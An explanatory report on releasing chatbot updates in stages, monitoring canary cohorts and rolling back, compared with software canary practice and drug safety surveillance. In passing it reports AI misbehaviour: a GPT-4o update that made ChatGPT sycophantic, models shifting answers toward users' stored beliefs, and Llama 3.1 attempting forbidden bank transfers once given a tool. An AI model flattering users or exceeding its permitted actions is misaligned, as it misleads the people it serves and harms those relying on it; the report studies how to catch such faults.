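# Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback of frontier conversational models

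## What is released when a chatbot is updated, and what does it mean to release it in stages?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an online service in which people type messages and a large language model writes the replies. The model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The company runs the model on computers it controls, so it can change the model for everyone overnight, often without an announcement, and users don't have to install anything. When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a mistake in an update can reach many of them within a day.

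Staged rollout means giving a change to progressively larger groups of users and deciding between stages whether to continue, hold or go back. Software companies have long worked this way. It is harder with chatbots, partly because their faults are often in tone or judgement and don't cause crashes, and partly because there are several kinds of change. For chatbots, "release" therefore needs a broad definition that covers any change to what users receive.

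### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The most basic part of a chatbot is its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Models with different weights are different models, even when they are made by the same method. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019, came in four sizes. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of its writing out of 10, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters and 6.91 for the version with 1.5 billion.

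In post-training, which comes next, developers show the model examples of good replies, then reward it for replies that score well on signals they have chosen. This also changes the weights, but it is meant to shape manner and judgement more than knowledge, and its effects can spread beyond the setting they were intended for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in goblin metaphors to a reward meant for a single optional personality, "Nerdy". Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, the mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions.

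Goblins do little harm, but the same kind of process caused a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people even when doing so was untruthful or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists likely causes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

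The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the service places before every conversation. Changing it requires no training. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no problems, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep replies short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line after four days.

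An update can also change the code around the model. A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and sampling code picks one. Serving code sends each request to a suitable machine and controls how much of the conversation the model receives. When either goes wrong, users may notice only that the model's answers have become worse. In 2025, bugs in this surrounding code affected Claude models without any new weights being involved. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record, describes one bug that degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from 5 August to 4 September and another that affected three models from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour and that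 a compiler bug disturbed the choice of tokens.

A chatbot's memory, meaning notes about a user that carry over between conversations, is usually added as text before the new conversation. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions with objective answers alongside stored notes about the user's beliefs. The median model shifted its answer towards those beliefs in 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations that provoke this failure, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory systems than when models simply read the earlier chats, and attributed much of the increase to the step that extracts the notes.

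Tools let a model take actions such as searching the web, running code or moving money. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. When the model Llama 3.1 could respond only in text, it never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of those that disguised the payment as an internal adjustment. These figures show that the model's words were a poor guide to its actions, but they do not measure a rise from zero, because the text-only version had no means of transferring money. The two models in the experiment are also old. Even so, a release that adds only a tool needs its own testing.

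Changes also interact. OpenAI judged that several changes in the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 came from three separate changes, each affecting different traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A company will struggle to trace a fault if it does not know which combination of parts a given user had on a given day.

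### One update, from staff to everyone

Suppose a company has retrained its chatbot to sound warmer. The chatbot has 100 million users, who each hold one conversation a day. Engineers first run a replay, which feeds past conversations to the new version without showing anyone its answers. Then the company's 3,000 employees use the new version for a week.

After that, the update goes to 1% of users, chosen at random. These million people are a cohort, the group that receives a release at a given stage. They are also a canary, a small first cohort that the company compares with people still on the old version to catch faults early. Because the choice is random, the company can use the same split for an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. Companies mostly run A/B tests to learn which version people prefer, rather than whether something has broken. People who tried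 the GPT-4o update in its A/B test liked it.

While the canary runs, the company collects telemetry, which is automatic measurements such as ratings, error counts and conversation lengths. A grader, here a second model, labels conversations for particular kinds of bad behaviour. The company has decided beforehand that the release must stay at 1% for at least three days, called the soak period. It has also set a trigger, a condition that pauses or reverses the rollout, which here is a clear rise in conversations where the chatbot encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine.

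Suppose the new version shows an unwanted behavior once in 100,000 conversations, and the old version showed it two thirds as often. Staff have 21,000 conversations with the new version in a week, which gives them about a one-in-five chance of seeing even one case. Three days of release to 1% of users produce about 30 cases, compared with 20 in an equally large group on the old version. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the company expands the release to 10% of users. Two days at that stage produce about 200 cases, compared with 133 on the old version, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It sets off the trigger for a rollback, and the company returns those ten million people to the old version, which it has kept ready.

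The staged release allowed about 230 such conversations. A release to everyone would have produced 1,000 on the first day and left nobody on the old version for comparison. This assumes that the grader catches every case and that someone thought to check medical conversations beforehand.

### Two purposes that call for different users

In the story above, the company wants to find behaviour it did not intend. A random share of users suits that purpose because it includes teenagers, people who write in Tamil and people in a crisis in roughly their usual proportions. A fault that appears when 1% of users have the update will therefore very probably appear when everyone has it.

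The other reason to stage a release is to keep a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, away from people who would misuse it. Releasing to a random 1% of users is nearly useless for this. If one user in 100,000 has bad intentions, a million random users include about ten such people, and for some kinds of harm one is enough. Trusted access, which means release to vetted people or organisations, suits this purpose, and companies now use it for some of their most capable models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, classifies staged deployment as a form of access control. In its example, a model goes first to small groups or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, then to verified commercial customers, then to researchers with credentials, and finally to the public.

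Vetted users are a poor canary group, though, because security engineers who probe a model for weeks may learn a lot about what it can do to a network without learning anything about how it talks to a lonely person. Choosing them is also a problem, since testers may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them.

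Confusing the two purposes has practical consequences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found deployment safeguards in all of them. However, it defines these safeguards as measures against unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities, so a company could implement every one and still send a sycophantic update to all its users in two days.

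### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The term "staged release" became familiar in AI through GPT-2, when it had a different meaning. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to concern that people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. MIT Technology Review reported that August that some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI only started describing its approach as a staged release in May 2019. Over nine months, it released four sizes of the same model, each free for anyone to download.

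| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper; OpenAI withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text and an updated report |

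OpenAI's early posts label the first three GPT-2 models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The last stage came on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) noted that day.

OpenAI wanted to use each interval between releases to find out what the next larger model might do. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff watched public forums for signs of misuse, tested the model for bias and tried to build detectors, while four outside institutions studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements. People found the 1.5-billion-parameter version only marginally more credible than the 774-million one (6.91 against 6.72), which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Other findings weighed against release. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists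 could retrain the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, although OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak support for staged release because the company was watching public forums, where, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, it could not expect to see a competent state agency or criminal group. OpenAI had also set no threshold for changing its plans; in August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use might change them. Other developers were also overtaking the release schedule. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence partly to give the field a test case of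 the whole process.

In 2019 OpenAI released a model in stages by giving everybody a series of stronger versions. A company that runs a chatbot on its own machines can instead give one version to more and more people. It can also measure what happens in their conversations, rather than searching forums for hints, and it can withdraw the version.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a file that anyone who downloads it can copy, pass on, and run on their own computer with no connection to the publisher. The publisher can delete the original page and post a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training, sometimes on just dozens of harmful examples, can also undo safeguards trained into the model.

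Releasing weights in stages, as OpenAI did, gives a developer time before the next stage but no way to reverse earlier ones. A developer can get some of the benefits of a hosted service by running the model itself for a while and publishing the weights later, provided the weights don't leak first. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

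### Three tests

The value of a staged release method depends on how many people are exposed to a fault before the company finds it, how long the company takes to find it, and how fully the company can undo it.

The GPT-4o update does badly on the first. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025, completed it the next day, and knew by the 27th that something was wrong. It then restored the old model in about a day, although a rollback cannot undo what people have already done on a model's advice. One of the Claude Code faults, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so fewer people encountered it, but it lasted from 26 March to 10 April 2026. With GPT-2, OpenAI could not count the people exposed and could not have undone anything.

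The first two tests conflict. A smaller cohort puts fewer people at risk, but it also produces fewer cases of a rare fault, so the fault takes longer to find. In the medicine example, the 1% canary produced 30 cases in three days, which was not enough, and a 0.1% canary would have needed a month to produce the same number.

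## How does software engineering expose a change gradually and undo it?

Long before chatbots existed, companies that run large websites had to balance exposing few users to a change against detecting faults quickly. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), says that new programs and new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. Engineers respond by sending out small changes often through an automated pipeline, a practice called continuous delivery. A fault in a small release is easier to trace and reverse.

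### A canary release, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a new version of the program that looks up prices. It has passed its automated tests, but tests never cover everything real customers do, so the pipeline installs the new version on a few machines and sends them a small share of live requests. These machines are called the canary, after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them sooner than it did people. The control is some or all of the service still running the old version.

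Kayenta, a free tool that Google and Netflix built together, automates the comparison. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips give 1% of traffic as a typical canary. They also recommend starting fresh copies of the old version as the control, usually three copies each of the old and new versions. A program that has just started can run slower than one that has been running for weeks, and engineers could mistake that difference for a fault in the new code.

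The service's owners choose what to measure. Google advises using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems a user would notice. For the price program, the best metrics are the share of requests that fail and the time each request takes. Processor use is a worse choice because it can rise without affecting anybody, and engineers who get too many such false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

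Kayenta, which plugs into the delivery system Spinnaker, then compares the two groups on each metric. Its default method, according to Spinnaker's manual *How canary judgment works*, is a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Kayenta flags a metric only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely outside a small band around zero. It turns the results into a score from 0 to 100, and a bad result on any metric the owners have marked as critical can set the score to zero.

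Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a passing score of 95 and treating scores from 75 up to 95 as marginal. If the new version passes, the pipeline sends it to more users. If the score is marginal, a person can decide what to do, and a failure triggers a rollback.

Passing a canary test means only that the test did not find a problem. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, responses take 23% longer on the canary, above the owners' limit of 20%, but the canary passes because the timings vary too much for the test to establish a difference.

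*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's internal system, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and needs at least five minutes of data for each. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more outage reviews in groups that don't use it. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. These are companies' estimates about their own tools, and careful teams may be both more likely to adopt canaries and less likely to cause incidents.

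The system also depends on engineers heeding its warnings. Davidovič and Beyer describe cases where engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. The system learns what is normal for each program from past releases, so if a team keeps resubmitting a dangerous change, the system eventually stops flagging it.

### Feature flags and error budgets

A feature flag is a switch inside a program that turns a feature on or off without anyone installing new code. Engineers can install a feature on every machine with its flag off, turn it on for 1% of users, and turn it off again in seconds if something breaks. But the program then contains two sets of instructions, and the unused set can remain there, forgotten, for years.

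An error budget is the amount of failure a company has decided to tolerate. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, equivalent to 43 minutes of complete outage. Teams that use up their budget commonly stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

In Google's example, a faulty release makes 20% of requests fail. If every user had it, it would exhaust that 30-day budget in 3.6 hours. On a canary with 5% of traffic, it makes only 1% of all requests fail, and the budget would last three days. The same dilution makes the fault harder to see, because a 1% error rate across the whole service may look like an ordinary bad day. Engineers therefore have to measure the canary and the control separately. SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarises a related warning from the engineer Lorin Hochstein that a slow rollout can make a problem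 harder to detect.

### How much exposure a canary saves

Exposure is the number of users who have a fault multiplied by how long they have it. In a service with 100 million users, a fault that reaches 1% of them for one hour produces one million user-hours of exposure. The same fault at 100% for 16 hours produces 1.6 billion, or 1,600 times as much. The smaller share of users accounts for a factor of 100, and the quicker reversal accounts for a factor of 16.

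This comparison assumes that the company can spot the fault within an hour at 1%. That is realistic for a crash but not for a rare fault. Suppose the company needs to see *N* cases before it recognises the problem, and then takes *T* hours to decide what to do and reverse the release. If the fault would produce *r* cases an hour with everyone on the new version, and a share *s* of users have it, then

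total cases = *N* + *s* × *r* × *T*.

The size of the canary affects only the second term. With *N* = 30, *r* = 50 and *T* = 16, a full release leads to 830 cases and a 1% canary to 38. The canary reduces cases by a factor of about 22, far less than 1,600, and takes 60 hours to produce the first 30 cases, compared with 36 minutes for a full release. In practice, a full release would probably need more than 30 cases because it leaves no control group.

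### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In 2012 it wrote new software so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

From 27 July, Knight installed the software on its eight order-routing servers, a few at a time over several days. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. On the missed server, the flag still activated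 Power Peg.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent out orders without stopping. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it ultimately lost over $460 million.

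Knight had installed the software in stages, but it had not run a canary. The exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the code would handle the programme's live orders. The rollback failed because Knight restored the old code without changing back the orders the code received. A chatbot company would take a similar risk if it restored a model's old weights but kept a system prompt or tool it had added for the new ones, because nobody might have tested that combination.

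The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier error in October 2011, when the company lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data and fixed only that specific problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013) and to have an independent consultant review how it deployed software, limited its financial exposure and responded to incidents.

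### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated this software. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The installed code also read files describing newly discovered attacks, and these files skipped the stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and sent them out after an automatic check, because it wanted to respond to attackers quickly.

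At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that required its software to examine a 21st piece of input. The installed code supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that earlier tests and releases did not expose the mismatch because they had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read that input. The program that checked new files did not catch it either, because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

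CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The Hacker News (2024) reported that it had crashed millions of Windows devices by then. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed again at startup before they could download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike's count of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

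CrowdStrike added checks on the number of inputs and widened its tests. It also began sending these files to a canary first and then to successively larger groups, with a soak period at each stage. Customers can now control when and where they receive the files. The company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra deployment stages as complete by August. Even a brief canary would very probably have caught this fault, because the affected machines crashed so soon.

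Like that file, a system prompt is text that an already released system reads, and it is quick to edit. An edit may also be urgent, for example to stop a harmful behaviour that users have just discovered. A run of harmless edits can make the next one seem safe, just as CrowdStrike cited its earlier successful releases as a reason for trusting the new file. A hosted chatbot has the advantage that its operator can restore the old prompt for everyone at once. However, a bad prompt doesn't crash anything, and the line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 stayed there for four days.

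### A misbehaving model still returns a normal response

Netflix had a similar gap in its checks on catalogue data, which determines which titles exist and whether they will play. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes how an engineer's manual fix emptied part of a data feed and stopped some titles from playing. Netflix's canaries for code detected nothing, because no code had changed. The company then built a canary for the data itself. In trials that deliberately corrupted the catalogue for about 0.2% of global traffic, the new canary detected the problem within four minutes.

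The most useful metric in those Netflix trials was how often people tried to start a video. It was more reliable than error rates because a program can process bad data without reporting an error. This problem is worse for chatbots, because the server records a successful request even when a model flatters someone or gives dangerous medical advice in fluent text. Netflix was also looking for gross faults, such as missing popular titles, which made errors ten times as common on the canary as on the control.

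At SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, Microsoft vice president Brendan Burns argued in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (March 2025) that new models and prompts are rarely clearly "working" or "broken". A change usually makes some answers better and others worse, so a company has to judge it across many conversations. TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* reports that the team behind Azure Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its cloud services, still measured response times and failed requests, but Burns said only users' feedback would show whether the system was working properly.

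This is questionable advice for a general chatbot, because people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update when they tried it. Burns's team also used language models to write tens of thousands of test cases and grade the results. According to TechTarget, an audience member asked how to stop the models from approving bad answers.

Other parts of the software method transfer more easily. Netflix keeps each viewer in the same group for the whole of a trial, and this matters even more for a chatbot. If a conversation moves from the new version to the old one, the old model reads what the new one wrote and may continue in the same manner, which makes the two versions harder to compare. Google advises that a canary for a system that processes long jobs should last at least as long as one job. By analogy, an afternoon-long canary cannot detect a harm that develops over weeks of conversation with the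 same person.

Error budgets work poorly for conversational models because they count all failures equally. That is reasonable when a customer can simply reload a page, but a company could hardly justify a monthly allowance of conversations that encourage people to stop taking their medicine.

Comparing each release only with the one before it is also risky. Davidovič and Beyer give the example of a test that checks whether a metric has risen by more than 5%. Ten releases in a row could pass that test while each making a chatbot 5% more likely to flatter people, which would leave it 63% more likely to do so than at the start. Google recommends checking metrics against fixed limits as well as comparing the canary with the control.

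Research on canaries for AI models consists mostly of recommendations. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) recommends treating the code, data, model and prompt as a single unit, and approving it only if it passes statistical tests that limit the chance of accepting a bad version. It acknowledges that the size of the benefit from such practices is "insufficiently quantified". For AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measures for deciding whether to release an agent and mechanisms for undoing its actions.

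Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured the effect of a canary on conventional prediction models rather than language models. Their system retrained a model as its data changed, put each new version through a two-stage canary, and rolled it back if it did worse than the old one. They ran it on 13 streams of data and scored it by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat all three of the simpler policies it was compared with on four streams.

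One likely reason is that a canary delays good updates as well as bad ones. The scoring also counts every error equally, so a canary gets no extra credit for preventing a rare but serious harm. For these models, the correct answers eventually arrived and showed which version had been right. Chatbots lack that advantage, so their canaries have to rely on weaker signals, and Anthropic's canaries missed some of the faults that degraded Claude in 2025.

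## How does drug safety monitoring find harms that trials missed?

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms that look like ordinary illness. A heart attack caused by a painkiller looks like any other, and the patient's doctor may never suspect the drug. Trials before approval reveal some of these harms. Others are found only through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and sometimes only after millions of people have taken the drug.

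### What a trial can rule out

In the United States, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it, and a fourth phase follows approval. The figures below come from *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
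| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show benefit in a specific population and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Continue checking safety | – |

Drug trials include more people in each phase, as software rollouts do at each stage, but even phase 3 includes only a tiny fraction of the people who may take a successful drug.

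Suppose *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that gives a clean trial only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

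*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 people take a drug and none develops liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. If ten million people then take the drug, it could harm 10,000 of them. A trial that gives half of its 3,000 participants a placebo (a dummy pill) can only rule out risks above 1 in 500.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a chatbot. If the staff in the earlier example had seen no fault in their 21,000 conversations, they could have ruled out only rates above 1 in 7,000, far higher than the actual rate of 1 in 100,000.

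The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise every case. Many people who don't take the drug also have heart attacks, so a trial has to show a difference between two groups, which usually takes many more participants. Observation therefore continues after approval, with far more people and much less control over who they are. About 4% of new drugs later leave the market because of serious effects that trials missed, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

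### Reports from doctors and patients

Much of this observation relies on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors or others submit unprompted when they suspect harm. In the US, these go to the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which has about 24 million reports dating back to 1969, according to an FDA presentation. Reports about vaccines go to a separate system, VAERS, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The UK equivalent, the Yellow Card scheme, takes reports from the public and health professionals.

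The main advantage of these systems is that they can find harms nobody predicted, because a parent can report anything that seems wrong. A grader finds only the kinds of behaviour it was designed to detect. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* describes VAERS reports as a possible first clue to a problem, which other studies can then investigate.

The reports have serious defects, though. The FDA warns that a report does not prove that the product caused the event, that many events never reach the agency, and that a patient and a company sometimes report the same event. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. The database also does not record how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a risk from it.

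Publicity and incentives also affect how many suspected harms people report. In October 2026 the US health department, under the vaccine sceptic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries, as Alvarado (2026) describes in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*. The payments may reduce under-reporting, but they will also make reports from before and after the change harder to compare.

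Without a denominator, analysts compare reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one drug, 30 of which mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 500 of which mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6.

Liver failure makes up six times as large a share of the reports for this drug as for the others, but this does not show that the drug multiplies the risk by six. Doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. A television programme may also have prompted 20 of the 30 reports. Without those, liver failure would account for 10 of 980 reports, and the ratio would be about 2. The ratio can even rise because a drug causes few other complaints, which makes liver failure a larger share of its reports.

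Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a signal to investigate. Draft FDA guidance from 2004 lists epidemiological studies, patient registries and surveys as ways to do this. Some signals are not confirmed. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026*, a vendor's summary, gives the example of GLP-1 drugs, which people take for diabetes and weight loss. Regulators reversed a July 2023 warning about suicidal thoughts after an analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients did not confirm the link.

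### RotaShield, 1998–1999

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the 1990s it killed about 20 children a year in the United States and an estimated 600,000 worldwide. The US licensed RotaShield, Wyeth Laboratories' rotavirus vaccine, on 31 August 1998.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* reports that in trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated babies and one of 4,633 in the control groups developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. Chance could explain the difference, but the package insert mentioned the condition and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring. The FDA also made Wyeth pay for a safety study at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California, as a condition of the licence.

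By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine, a number that chance could explain. Babies had received roughly 1.5 million doses by June, and counting one week after each dose gives about 28,800 infant-years. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted 51 babies with intussusception for every 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 cases would have occurred in those weeks by chance, and VAERS had reports of only 11 among babies vaccinated before June.

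But VAERS usually receives only some of the cases, and the reported cases had a suspicious pattern. Twelve of the 15 babies fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first of the three doses. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine. CDC then looked at early data from Kaiser and from Minnesota. Both showed a rate of about 300 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, but these rates were based on only one baby at Kaiser and three in Minnesota.

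CDC acknowledged that none of this was conclusive, but on 16 July, ten and a half months after the vaccine was licensed, it recommended postponing its use until November. Rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting for better data would do little harm. Wyeth stopped distribution the same day and withdrew the vaccine in October.

Larger studies confirmed the suspicion, as Iskander, Haber and colleagues (2004) report in *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Vaccinated babies were 37 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose, and the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 babies. At that rate, the original trials would have included only one or two extra cases, too few to establish a link.

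By the end of 1999, VAERS had reports of 112 cases that had begun before mid-August. Many of these babies had fallen ill before the suspension, and news of it probably prompted people to report cases they had not reported at the time. Iskander and colleagues estimated under-reporting at about 50%. Even so, the system worked well because the condition was rare, easy to diagnose and quick to appear.

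### Rofecoxib, 1999–2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to cause less stomach damage than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. By the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004, more than 80 million people had taken it and annual sales had passed $2.5 billion, according to the commentary *Failing the Public Health*. The commentary blames both Merck and the FDA for ignoring warning signs.

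The first clear warning came from a trial called VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The published paper presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks.

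The paper also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a statement by editors of the journal that published the paper, cites a memorandum showing that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three cases more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission. The published count of 17 heart attacks against four was already alarming, so the omission did not hide the danger. It did make the risk look smaller in patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, where the count was nine against four instead of 12 against four.

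Outside researchers raised the issue early. Mukherjee (2001) found a heart attack rate of 0.74% a year with rofecoxib, against 0.52% among people taking a placebo in other trials, and called for studies designed to measure the risk. The comparison was weak evidence because people in the other trials did not have arthritis serious enough to qualify for VIGOR. In a September 2001 letter quoted in Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline*, the FDA told Merck that its promotion of the drug minimised the VIGOR findings. The US label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

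The dispute finally ended with APPROVe, a trial meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It randomly assigned 2,586 people to rofecoxib or a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo. That is about seven extra cases a year for every 1,000 people taking the drug. The safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial, and it ended on 30 September 2004, two months early.

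The two groups in APPROVe had similar rates for the first 18 months, so a shorter trial would probably have missed the problem. The trial also had no formal stopping rule, the medical counterpart of a rollout's trigger. Its safety board periodically reviewed the data and used its judgement about whether to continue.

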